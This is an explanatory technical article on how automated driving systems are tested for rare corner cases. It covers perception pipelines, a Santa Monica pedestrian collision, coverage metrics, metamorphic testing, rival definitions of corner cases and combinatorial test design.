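# Corner Cases in the Testing of Automated Driving Systems

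## What a driving system's tests have to cover

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, within stated limits, without a human driving. Such systems already carry passengers on public roads. One operator, Waymo, reports more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Developers test an ADS on recorded sensor data, in simulation, on closed tracks and in traffic. But traffic produces more situations than anyone can test, and many failures occur in situations that are rare, that nobody foresaw or that the system handles badly. Engineers call these corner cases, although authors define the term differently, as Houben, Abrecht and colleagues note in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021).

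Driverless cars face the familiar hazard of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a tall vehicle. On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody on board struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary account in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone when the girl crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles, one of them a large SUV. She reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the system detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact.

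### From sensor to brake

Many designs divide the driving task into five stages: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Each stage can fail in its own way when a child runs out from behind a van.

Cameras record images. Lidar measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Radar does much the same with radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching. While the child is behind the van, the van hides her from the cameras and the lidar. She may first appear in the data as a strip of sleeve a few pixels wide and a handful of lidar points at the edge of the bumper.

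Perception software, which typically relies on neural networks, turns this raw data into a world model, usually a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as "car" or "pedestrian". *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) sorts the possible errors by kind: the list may omit the child, understate her speed, or label her a cyclist.

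Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. If a child has been visible for only a tenth of a second, the system has observed hardly any movement to extrapolate, so its estimate depends mostly on assumptions about how people behave near stopped vehicles. Planning then computes a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at every point. The car might brake in its lane, or brake and steer away if the next lane is free. Control converts the trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle, within the limits of the tyres and road surface.

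Delays add up along the chain. A car at 17 mph covers about 7.6 metres (25 feet) every second, so a half-second delay in perception leaves nearly four metres less for braking, however good the planner is. But an early error is sometimes harmless. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that mistakes an unfamiliar road sign for another sign that also requires the car to stop, so the car still behaves correctly. Testers examine both the perception software and the vehicle because a corner case for the software need not be one for the vehicle.

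### One network in place of the chain

An end-to-end system replaces the chain with a single neural network that turns sensor data into a driving plan or steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that build such systems.

When developers train a driving system as one network, the part that computes the plan can use details that an object list would drop. The list may hold "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, 2 metres per second" but omit that the pedestrian is a child looking at a ball in the road. However, a single network makes failures harder to diagnose. With separate modules, a tester can compare the system's object list with that of a reference system that observed the same street, and so establish whether perception missed the child or the planner braked late. A pure end-to-end network has no object list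 to compare, so the tester must work out the cause from only a trajectory that came too close to the child.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the article treats the dispute as open. The competing designs also overlap more than the dispute suggests. In the system that Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes, the parts exchange embeddings (lists of numbers without a fixed human meaning), and training can adjust all the parts together, as in an end-to-end network. The system also outputs objects and road layout in readable form, and a separate onboard validation layer checks its trajectories. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than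 people think* calls the system a hybrid.

### Training data and the missing specification

All of these designs rely heavily on neural networks, which get their behaviour from training data. For a simple steering network, the data are camera images, each labelled with the steering angle a human driver used at that moment. A training program feeds the images through the network, measures how far the resulting angles are from the labels, and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, to reduce the difference. It repeats this many thousands of times. For a pedestrian detector, the labels are typically boxes people have drawn around the pedestrians in each image.

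Nobody writes down what the finished network should do with each input. No engineer can turn the requirement "detect every pedestrian" into a rule about pixels that covers every case. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) argue in *DeepTest* that a detailed specification for steering would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver. The training data take the place of a specification, but they have gaps. Houben and colleagues hold that no training set can realistically be large enough to capture all situations. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which many detection datasets lack because nobody foresaw them, so a network would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. They also warn that two networks with the same measured performance can have completely different faults.

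The car industry has traditionally argued for safety under ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, which implicitly assumes that engineers can specify everything a component does. But according to the literature that Hoss and colleagues review, engineers can fully specify a perception system only by defining its training set, so tests of it remain incomplete.

### Scenes, scenarios and the input space

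Testers need terms to describe what they have tried. A scene is a snapshot of the road, the vehicles, the people and their positions, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes. In one scene from Santa Monica, five vehicles are queuing at a stop sign and a child is getting out of the last one. In a later scene, she is in the gap behind the SUV, and in the next, she is in front of the Waymo car.

Small differences in the description change the test. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened its own investigation, it wrote that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, citing video from a school camera and the car, describes the queue at the stop sign. A driver might reasonably expect different things of a double-parked car and a queue about to move, so a simulation of one account does not test the other.

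The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an ADS is designed to work. The usual definition comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International, and includes environment, geography, time of day, traffic and road features. An ODD might be "city streets up to 35 mph, day or night, no snow". In Santa Monica, the sky was clear, the road was dry and it was half past eight in the morning, so the weather and light were well within such an ODD. The difficulty came from the timing and from who could see whom.

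A network receives sensor data such as camera images rather than these words, and its input space is the set of all inputs it can receive. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, allows $256^{10{,}000}$ combinations, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Most of them look like static and will never come from a camera on a road, but the rest are still far too many to list. The phrase "dry road, daylight" covers a huge number of images, and a network may treat two of them quite differently. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) shows such a pair from a test of a steering network with Nvidia's DAVE-2 design. The network correctly steered left for one image of a bend, but it steered right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version of the same image.

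### Why covering the code does not cover the network

Test coverage is the share of a stated set that the tests have exercised. The set may consist of weather conditions, scenarios or parts of a program, and a coverage figure means little until one knows which. In conventional software the set is often the branches of the code, the alternative routes that a program can take at each decision. A small braking program might look like this:

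```
if pedestrian_ahead:
    if distance_in_metres < 30:
        brake_hard()
    else:
        slow_down()
else:
    keep_speed()
```

The two decisions have four branches. A test with a pedestrian at 10 metres and a test with an empty road execute three of them, giving 75 per cent branch coverage. A third test, with a pedestrian at 50 metres, brings coverage to 100 per cent. Full coverage shows that every rule the programmer wrote has run at least once, but it does not prove the program correct. All three tests could pass without anyone noticing that 30 metres is too short a distance for stopping from motorway speed.

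That assurance disappears with a neural network. A network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. Tian and colleagues write a simple two-layer network as

$$f(x) = \sigma(\theta^{(2)} \cdot \sigma(\theta^{(1)} \cdot x)),$$

where $x$ is the input, $\theta^{(1)}$ and $\theta^{(2)}$ are the weights of the two layers and $\sigma$ is the activation function. The code that runs this network is a loop of multiplications and additions, and it executes the same lines for an empty road as for a road with a child in it. No line says "if pedestrian". Retraining can turn a good network into a dangerous one by changing the numbers in $\theta$, while the code and its branches stay exactly as they were.

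Pei and colleagues found that a single random input was enough to reach 100 per cent code coverage in most of the networks they tested. The same input activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons. They named this share neuron coverage and proposed it as a replacement for code coverage. Branch coverage therefore cannot serve as evidence that a network has met a wide range of situations, whether or not neuron coverage is a good guide to behaviour.

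### Deciding whether a response was right

Coverage describes what the tests exercised, not whether the system responded correctly. To judge that, a tester needs a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the response to a test was correct. Choosing one is difficult. If the oracle is "no collision", the car in Santa Monica failed. Waymo instead compares the car with its model of a fully attentive human driver, which predicts contact at about 14 mph in the same situation. By that standard, contact at under 6 mph is a success. The lower speed is Waymo's own figure. According to the NTSB account, the car braked from 17 mph, but the account gives no impact speed and leaves the probable cause open.

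The obvious oracle for a single network is a human label for every test image, but labelling is slow and expensive. Pei and colleagues avoid it by running several networks on the same input. If one steers left while the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong. This method cannot expose a mistake that all the networks make, and networks trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes.

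Another way round the problem is a metamorphic relation, a known relation between the outputs that a program should give for two related inputs. *DeepRoad* (2018) explains the idea with the sine function. A tester who does not know the sine of 0.7 can still run the program on 0.7 and on −0.7 and check that the results differ only in sign. In general, for a program $p$, a change $f_I$ to the input and a matching change $f_O$ to the output, the relation is

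$$p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i)) \quad \text{for every input } i.$$

For a steering network, $f_I$ might add light rain to the image, and $f_O$ would then leave the steering angle unchanged, because light rain should barely affect steering.

"Barely" needs a number. If the tester demands identical angles, harmless wobbles of a fraction of a degree will set off false alarms, and if the tolerance is too wide, real faults will slip through. Tian and colleagues tie the tolerance to the errors that the network makes anyway. Their relation is

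$$(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \, MSE_{orig},$$

where $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the human label for the original image, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle for the altered image, $MSE_{orig}$ is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and $\lambda$ is a factor that the tester sets. Suppose the mean squared error is 4 square degrees. With $\lambda = 4$ the network may then stray up to 4 degrees from the label, and with $\lambda = 9$ up to 6 degrees. The relation still needs a label for each original image. What it saves is the labelling of the altered copies, of which a test program can generate thousands.

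Tian and colleagues applied this relation to three steering networks from a public competition run by the online school Udacity. The altered images that broke the relation had a mean squared error of 0.41, compared with 0.035 for their originals. Some violations were not faults, because after a rotation of 30 degrees the original steering angle may no longer be correct. Tian and colleagues therefore reported faults only for kinds of alteration that left the network's average error close to its original value. However, if the network failed on nearly every image with a certain kind of rain, this rule would discard those failures too.

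A metamorphic relation can reveal inconsistent outputs, but not errors that a network makes consistently. If a detector misses a child beside a van in both dry weather and rain, the two outputs agree and the test passes. When a test does fail, it identifies one input on which one system went wrong. Testers still have to determine what makes that input a corner case and by whose definition, how to find others like it before the public encounters them, and whether a different network, or the same network in a vehicle with its cameras mounted elsewhere, would also fail on it.

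## What counts as a corner case

Participants at a 2021 workshop on edge cases, held by the European ARCADE project, asked whether corner, edge and critical cases were synonyms and complained that each community used the terms differently. *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (Kalisvaart, 2021) collects their comments alongside definitions from standards bodies, a United Nations working group and researchers.

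A tester who defines corner cases by weather and traffic can list them before anyone has trained a network, but one who defines them by the network's mistakes has to run the network first and redo the list after every retraining.

### Rare combinations of ordinary conditions

The oldest of these meanings comes from conventional testing. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes a corner case as a combination of normal operating conditions, such as an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. A designer should expect each condition, though the combination may be rare.

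If each of the four conditions holds on 5 per cent of the miles a fleet drives, and they are independent, all four coincide on $0.05^4$ of the miles, or one in 160,000. A single driver might never meet the combination, but a fleet that covers 200 million miles would drive about 1,250 miles in it. The conditions are not independent, since ice and a low sun are both common on winter mornings, so the true figure could be much higher. Calling a combination rare is therefore of little use without stating the fleet's size and where it drives.

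Koopman and his co-authors reserve the term edge case for a rare situation that needs specific design attention. The icy scene becomes one only if the combination produces some new effect in the system. For instance, glare might delay detection by half a second while ice lengthens the stopping distance, and the car might cope with either but not both. If it copes with both without special design work, the scene is a corner case but not an edge case. Conversely, a light haze that a human driver would barely notice is an edge case but not a corner case if perception fails in it. An edge case stops being one once engineers have found and handled it.

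Standards bodies define corner cases differently. *Edge case* (2022), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, defines an edge case as a single rare but plausible value and a corner case as a combination of such values. Pedestrians are common in city streets, so the presence of one would not count toward a corner case under BSI's definition. The German-American specification DIN SAE SPEC 91381, which Kalisvaart quotes, requires that the combination be rare and also challenge the system's capabilities. If a car handles the icy scene easily, the scene is still a corner case under Koopman and colleagues' definition but not under the specification's.

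A combination can also change what the car should do. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares two situations in which a person has a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any adequate training set contains people, poles and stop signs. A tester who combines listed conditions will find this case only if the list includes whether the pole is fixed, and will miss a bear in the road if the list doesn't include bears.

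In that later article, Koopman uses "edge case" more broadly, for anything under-represented in the training data, including common objects. He adds that any mistake without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case, and concedes that some will object. The objection is reasonable, because if a mistake is enough to prove that the system had too little training on something, nobody can check whether too little training caused the mistake. The definition would also cover mistakes with other causes, such as a programming bug in a planner or thousands of wrong labels in a detector's training data.

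### Whatever the system gets wrong

Houben and colleagues define corner cases as inputs that lead to unexpected or incorrect behaviour of the AI function. *Space, Time, and Interaction* (Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues, 2022) quotes this definition in its review of competing ones. The definition covers failures that weather and traffic don't explain, such as the steering network that turned towards the guardrail at a slightly darkened bend. It also covers an example from Porsche's *Identifying corner cases* (2025), in which a flatbed truck is carrying a car that faces backwards, and the cameras of a vehicle cutting in behind the truck misidentify this car as oncoming traffic.

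The problem with defining corner cases as the inputs a network gets wrong is that their number depends on how good the network is. Given the same 50,000 pedestrians photographed in clear daylight, a detector that misses 2 per cent of them has 1,000 corner cases, many of them ordinary, while a detector that misses 0.1 per cent has 50. The definition also requires a test oracle to identify the errors.

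Some researchers who study errors do not count every error as a corner case. *Criteria for Uncertainty-based Corner Cases Detection in Instance Segmentation* (2024) is about networks that outline each object in an image. It sorts their detections into correct ones, false alarms and three categories of corner case, so an ordinary false alarm does not count as a corner case.

### Unpredictable, relevant and in the way

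*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) defines a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern automated driving system cannot predict. All three conditions must hold, which is meant to exclude errors and surprises that make no difference to the drive. An aircraft that suddenly enters the top of the camera image is unpredictable but irrelevant to driving. A pedestrian who behaves erratically is a relevant object but may be too far from the car's path to matter.

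To apply the definition, they propose a detector with two networks. One assigns each pixel of the image to one of 19 classes, such as road, sky or person. The other receives the preceding video frames and predicts the current one, $\hat{x}_t$. The difference from the real frame,

$$e_t = \hat{x}_t - x_t,$$

shows where the prediction failed. The detector then checks whether a large error coincides with a relevant class in a place the car is about to cross.

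A child who runs out from behind a van meets all three conditions. A child standing still in the lane does not, even if the car's pedestrian detector misses her and the car may hit her, because a motionless figure is easy to predict and the prediction error is therefore small. This is a problem with the definition itself, since an object can be predictable and still go undetected. The list of classes leaves another gap. Bolte and colleagues count only eight mobile classes as relevant, from persons to trains, so a tree lying across the road is classed as "vegetation" and does not qualify. This gap is a limit of their implementation, and a longer list would close it.

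Relevance also depends on the task. Rösch and colleagues describe a pedestrian who stops in the middle of the road to tie her shoes while an automated car is still far away. Her path is rare and valuable data for a network that is learning to predict how pedestrians move. It hardly matters for the car at that distance, but it would matter a great deal if the car were close. Their other example is a vehicle that runs a red light. Its path looks normal unless the colour of the light is known, so a tester who has recorded only positions and speeds cannot recognise it as a corner case.

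### Levels from pixel to scenario

Another approach sorts corner cases by where the unusual thing lies. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes five levels, ordered from the easiest to detect in theory to the hardest.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Brightness or colour values in part or all of the image | The car turns west and the setting sun blinds the camera |
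| Domain | The surroundings as a whole | A car from continental Europe leaves the Channel Tunnel and everyone is driving on the left |
| Object | A thing the network does not know | A bear is standing in a residential street |
| Scene | A known thing in an odd place or number | A storm has blown a tree onto the street |
| Scenario | The course of events over several images | A person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer |

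The examples are detailed enough for a team to go out and record them. The levels are less useful for deciding what belongs on the list. Breitenstein and colleagues adopt the definition by Bolte and colleagues, but two of their examples do not fit it, because a dead pixel is not an object in the road and an open railway crossing poses no danger.

They further divide scenarios into risky ones (known and dangerous), novel ones (unknown and harmless) and anomalous ones (unknown and dangerous). The scenario with the person behind the trailer is anomalous. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a pedestrian briefly hidden by passing traffic and calls that scenario risky. Both labels can be right, because "known" here means that something similar occurred in training. Without the training set, nobody can say which label fits the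 scenario with the girl in Santa Monica.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that the literature lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the BMW and Daimler systems that drive the car with a human ready to take over work only in traffic jams. The criticism is fair for the examples, which come from what people find unusual, but less so for the scheme, since several of its categories already depend on what the network saw in training.

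An extension of the scheme by Heidecker and colleagues added lidar and radar and grouped the levels into layers. As Bogdoll and colleagues describe it, the sensor layer covers faults such as dead pixels, the content layer runs from domain to scene, and the temporal layer holds the scenarios. A separate method layer covers failures that arise because the network itself reaches its limits. Heidecker and colleagues (2024), in *Corner cases in machine learning processes*, later split that layer into three levels:

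- **Input level:** the data are at fault, for example because people labelled some of the training images wrongly.
- **Model level:** the fault lies in the network's design or in what it has failed to learn, for example when it is too unsure of an object to classify it reliably.
- **Deployment level:** the network runs in conditions that its developers did not specify, or without a sensor signal it needs.

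These levels are defined by causes, unlike "object" and "scene", which refer to what is visible in an image. One failure can therefore belong to several levels. If a detector fails in snow, the environment has changed (domain level), and the developers may also have trained it for the wrong conditions (deployment level). Heidecker and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is the same either way.

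### A loss weighted by relevance

Heidecker and colleagues also offer a definition that yields a number. In words, a corner case is relevant to the task, the network's prediction for it is highly uncertain, and the network would probably improve if the training data held more cases like it. The mathematical version starts from the loss, a number that grows with the error in an output. It multiplies the loss by a weight for relevance and compares the result with a threshold $\tau$:

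$$\min_{\hat{y}} \int w(x, y, c)\, l(y, \hat{y})\, p(y \mid x)\, dy > \tau.$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the true answer, $\hat{y}$ the predicted answer and $l$ the loss. The weight $w$ can depend on the context $c$, such as the distance to an object, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each true answer given the input. (The published formula has "arg min" where this one has "min". Strictly, that would return the best prediction instead of its loss, which is what the threshold needs.)

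If the weight is the same for all possible answers, the left-hand side is the weight times the expected loss. For example, a pedestrian just ahead of the car might have an expected loss of 0.3 and a weight of 5, while a bush far from the road might have an expected loss of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5. The products are 1.5 and 0.45, so a threshold of 1 selects the pedestrian but not the bush, even though the expected loss for the bush is three times as large.

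However, the formula does not match the description in words. The minimum is the loss of the best possible predictor, which uses the true probabilities $p(y \mid x)$. Any remaining loss comes from ambiguity in the input, and more training data cannot remove it.

An example with two images shows the conflict, where the loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, and the weight is 5.

- **A clear picture of an electric scooter and its rider.** The true class is "scooter rider" with probability 0.99, so the best predictor has an expected loss of 0.01 and a weighted loss of 0.05. By the formula this is no corner case. A network that never saw a scooter in training, and calls the rider a pedestrian, has an expected loss of 0.99 and a weighted loss of 4.95. Scooter pictures are exactly what it needs.
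- **A grey smudge in fog.** It is a pedestrian with probability 0.6 and a post with probability 0.4. The best predictor says "pedestrian" and has an expected loss of 0.4, or 2.0 with the weight. The formula makes this a corner case, although a million more smudges of the same kind would not help.

Elsewhere in the article, Heidecker and colleagues mention samples on which the trained network has a high loss, and uncertainty that training can reduce. A definition based on these ideas would subtract the best predictor's expected loss from the trained network's and weight the difference. The scooter would score 4.9, and the smudge would score zero if the trained network also predicts "pedestrian". This measure would still be imperfect, because part of the difference may come from a network too small or badly designed to learn the task, and because nobody knows the true probabilities for real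 streets.

The weights are the other weak point. Schmidt and colleagues object that they are ambiguous and that the score depends on a particular model. *What Does Really Count?* (Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that a team can at least make such weights explicit. It weights each wrongly classified pixel by criteria such as crowding, the kind of object and the time left before a collision. A toy example scores how well a predicted outline of a person matches the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. The weighted score falls from 0.46 to 0.37 as the person gets closer, even though the two outlines overlap equally every time. Someone still has to choose the weights, however. If another team gives the bush a weight of 1.2, its product rises to 1.08 and it becomes a corner case too.

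### Low density in the training data

The proposal of Schmidt and colleagues avoids both weights and lists of examples. They call a new input $\tilde{x}$ with its correct label $\tilde{y}$ a corner case if and only if the pair has almost no probability under the training data $D$:

$$P_D(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}) \approx 0.$$

They distinguish two forms. In a semantic corner case something new appears in one part $\bar{d}$ of an otherwise familiar image:

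$$P_D(\tilde{y}) \approx 0, \qquad P_D(\tilde{x}_{\bar{d}}) \approx 0, \qquad P_D(\tilde{x}) > 0.$$

In a covariate corner case the labels are familiar but the image as a whole is not:

$$P_D(\tilde{x}) \approx 0, \qquad P_D(\tilde{y}) > 0.$$

One illustration uses Cityscapes, a set of street images that contains neither aeroplanes nor bad weather. For a network trained on it, an aeroplane on the road would be a semantic corner case, and fog would be a covariate one. If developers add foggy images to the training data, fog is no longer a corner case.

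Defining corner cases by probability requires a way to assign probabilities to images. Using only the frequencies in a set of $N$ different training images would give each of them a probability of $1/N$ and every other image zero. Apart from exact duplicates, every new image would then be a corner case, even the next frame of the same empty road. None of them could be a semantic corner case, because that type requires the whole image to have a probability above zero.

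The definition makes sense only if similar images count as near one another, so it requires a measure of similarity. The usual solution, which Schmidt and colleagues also use in their detector, is to have a network turn each image into a list of numbers, called features, and to estimate how densely the training images lie around the new one in that space. The result depends on the features, and even a change of scale can reverse which of two images is rarer. Suppose the density of training images is 0.02 per unit at brightness 10 and 0.004 per unit at brightness 100, so the brighter image is rarer. Switching to a natural logarithmic scale multiplies each density by the brightness, giving 0.2 and 0.4, so the darker image becomes the rarer one. The definition therefore depends on a model, namely the network that supplies the features, although Schmidt and colleagues criticise the weighted loss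 for depending on a model.

Their formula also doesn't match their text. They want semantic corner cases to include unfamiliar variants of known categories, which would cover the pedestrian in costume whom Bogdoll and colleagues describe. But her correct label is still "pedestrian", one of the most common in the data, so she doesn't meet the condition $P_D(\tilde{y}) \approx 0$.

Low density does not mean that a scene is dangerous or that a network will get it wrong. A network may handle an oddly painted car well. Higher density does not guarantee success either, since Koopman warns that additional training sometimes fails to correct the behaviour it was meant to fix. A child hidden behind a parked car does not appear in the image at all. Schmidt and colleagues treat such scenes separately, because the system has to infer the danger from earlier images or prior knowledge, and leave them to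 future work.

### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

Car makers have to argue that a vehicle is safe, whatever they call its difficult cases. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the companion to ISO 26262. It deals with hazards caused by insufficient specification or performance, such as when a camera works as built but cannot cope with glare.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are safe and whether they are known, as Ansys' *What is SOTIF* explains. Engineers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to find the unknown hazardous ones so they can address those too. "Unknown" means that nobody considered the scenario during design, according to Validas' *What Is ISO 21448?*. Breitenstein and colleagues instead mean that the scenario was not in the network's training data. A scenario can be unknown in one sense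 but not the other. Engineers may know about snow but have no images of it, and a large training set may contain thousands of oddities that no engineer has looked at.

ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* defines a triggering condition as a specific condition in a scenario that sets off a system reaction which may lead to a hazardous event. For example, low sun might make a car brake late because its camera handles glare poorly. With a better camera, the same sun would not trigger this reaction. This definition therefore ties a difficult condition to a weakness in a particular system and to possible harm on the road, but does not require the condition to be rare.

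### A person printed on a van

Heidecker and colleagues show a cab with an advertisement that has a person printed on it. They call it a corner case because the network detects a person who is not real, though they admit that the network technically did nothing wrong.

In a similar scene on a dry afternoon, a delivery van is parked at the kerb ten metres ahead, close to the car's path. The van has a life-size photograph of a woman on its side. The detector classifies the photograph as a pedestrian, and the car brakes hard with traffic behind it.

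| Definition | Is the printed person a corner case? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of ordinary conditions (Koopman and colleagues) | Hardly: vans with advertisements are common in daylight | Traffic and the list of conditions |
| Edge case (Koopman and colleagues) | Yes, if such vans are rare and nobody has designed for them | Traffic, model and design work so far |
| Incorrect behaviour (Houben and colleagues) | Yes if the task is to find people, no if it is to find human figures | Model and task |
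| Unpredictable relevant object (Bolte and colleagues) | No: the parked van and its picture are easy to predict | Model and task |
| Levels (Breitenstein and colleagues; Heidecker and colleagues) | Yes, as a new object, a known one in an odd place, or a model-level failure | Data and, for the later levels, model and deployment |
| Weighted loss, as the formula stands (Heidecker and colleagues) | No: the best possible predictor would recognise a photograph | Task and true probabilities |
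| Weighted loss of the trained network | Yes at ten metres | Data, model and task |
| Low density (Schmidt and colleagues) | Yes if the training data lack such vans, but in neither of the two forms | Data and the features used |
| Triggering condition (ISO 21448) | Yes, because the needless braking may cause a collision | Model, vehicle and traffic |

The low-density row needs explaining. The correct label for the printed woman is "van", which is common in the training data, and the image as a whole looks like any other street. What is rare is the pairing of a woman's shape with the label "van". The general formula covers that, but the semantic form requires a new label and the covariate form an unfamiliar image. Schmidt and colleagues hold that their two forms can describe all the older examples, and this scene suggests that they need a third. (If the label set had its own class for advertisements,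 and the training data contained none, the scene would be semantic.)

The definitions diverge further when the training data, the network or the van's position changes. If developers add 5,000 correctly labelled pictures of such vans to the training set, the scene no longer has a low density, and its level becomes doubtful. It is still incorrect behaviour if the retrained network reports a pedestrian. If the data stay the same but developers install a different network that recognises the photograph, the error disappears, along with the high loss and the triggering condition. The density changes only if it is computed from the new network's features. If the system stays the same but the van is moved 80 metres away, well off the car's route, the detector still makes its mistake, but the loss has less weight and the car has no reason to brake.

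A tester who reports "a corner case" without naming the definition, the training data, the network and the task leaves out most of what another team would need to use the finding. This is true even if one does not accept the stronger view of Heidecker and colleagues that test results do not transfer to a new specification at all.

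## How the operational design domain divides the input space

An operator can use an ODD such as "city streets up to 35 mph, day or night, no snow or heavy rain" to decide when a car may drive, but engineers must turn it into specific situations before they can test the car. How they do this determines which corner cases the tests can reveal.

### From a description to a test

The first step is to list the attributes, the ways in which one drive can differ from another. The definition in J3016 offers no checklist for this, but ISO 34503, the international standard for describing ODDs, arranges attributes under scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, which include the traffic and the car itself. A short list for the city ODD might look like this:

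| Group | Attribute | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road layout | Straight, bend, junction with lights, junction without lights |
| Scenery | Kerbside | Empty, parked cars, parked vans, building site |
| Environment | Light | Daylight, low sun, dusk, night |
| Environment | Rain | None, drizzle, light, moderate |
| Environment | Road surface | Dry, wet, icy, covered in leaves |
| Dynamic | Traffic | None, light, dense, queuing |
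| Dynamic | Nearest pedestrian | None, adult, child, wheelchair user |
| Dynamic | Speed of the car | Up to 10, 10–20, 20–30, 30–35 mph |

The second step is to divide each attribute into discrete values. Road layouts already come in separate kinds, but rain and the height of the sun vary continuously. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out that combinatorial methods work only with a finite set of values. Someone therefore has to decide, for example, whether "low sun" means below 10 degrees or below 20.

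Next, the engineers exclude combinations they consider impossible. Ruling out a dry road in any kind of rain removes 12,288 of the 65,536 combinations in the table. This is risky because the road is still dry when a shower starts, and a car may well meet that combination. Coverage figures usually count only the valid combinations, so the tests can reach 100 per cent without testing a dry road in rain.

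The engineers then choose which of the remaining combinations to test and assign exact values to each. "Child, parked vans, low sun" might become a child 1.2 metres tall who steps out from behind the second van when the car is 18 metres away and travelling at 22 mph. With a half-second delay and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 12 metres to stop. If the engineers shorten the distance from 18 metres to 10, the car hits the child, although the description in words is the same.

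### Covering every pair

At one minute per simulated test, a single computer could run all 65,536 combinations in about 45 days. With sixteen attributes of four values each, it would need more than 8,000 years, and real ODDs have more attributes than that. Combinatorial testing needs far fewer tests because it covers every combination of values for any few attributes, rather than for all attributes at once. According to Hoss and colleagues, the forerunner of ISO 21448 already suggested this method. It assumes that most failures need only a few conditions. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies of real software in which tests of two- to four-way combinations could find more than 90 per cent of the failures.

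Three attributes with two values each are enough to show the method. They allow eight combinations, but four tests contain every pair of values:

| Test | Weather | Light | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Absent |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Present |
| 3 | Rain | Day | Present |
| 4 | Rain | Night | Absent |

Rain occurs with night, night with a pedestrian, and a pedestrian with rain. No test has a pedestrian on a rainy night.

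Mathematicians call such a table a covering array. Its strength is the number $t$ for which any $t$ columns contain every combination of their values at least once, so the table above has strength two. For the eight attributes of the city ODD, there are 28 ways to choose two attributes and 16 pairs of values for each choice:

$$\binom{8}{2} \cdot 4^2 = 448.$$

One test contains 28 of these pairs, so covering them all takes at least $448/28 = 16$ tests. There are $56 \cdot 64 = 3{,}584$ triples, and each test contains 56 of them, so covering them all takes at least 64 tests.

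These minimums assume that no pair or triple appears twice. For pairs, testers can achieve this with 16 tests when there are five four-valued attributes, but with more attributes some pairs have to repeat. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives the smallest sets as 19 tests for six attributes and 21 for seven, so eight attributes need at least 21. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, found a set of 24 tests for twelve four-valued attributes. Dropping four of those attributes leaves 24 tests that cover the other eight, so the minimum for the city ODD is between 21 and 24.

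The higher minimum for triples follows from the one for pairs. Any set of tests that covers all triples can be divided into four groups, one for each light condition. Each group must contain every pair of values of the other seven attributes, which takes at least 21 tests, so the whole set has at least 84. For combinations of four values, fixing two attributes gives 16 groups of at least 19 tests each, or at least 304 in total.

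| Size of combination | Number of combinations | Tests needed, at least | Largest share that 24 tests could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 values | 448 | 21 | 100% |
| 3 values | 3,584 | 84 | 37.5% |
| 4 values | 17,920 | 304 | 9.4% |
| All 8 values | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.04% |

The US standards institute NIST notes that the exact minimum size of most covering arrays is unknown. Testers use programs that produce small test sets but do not guarantee the smallest.

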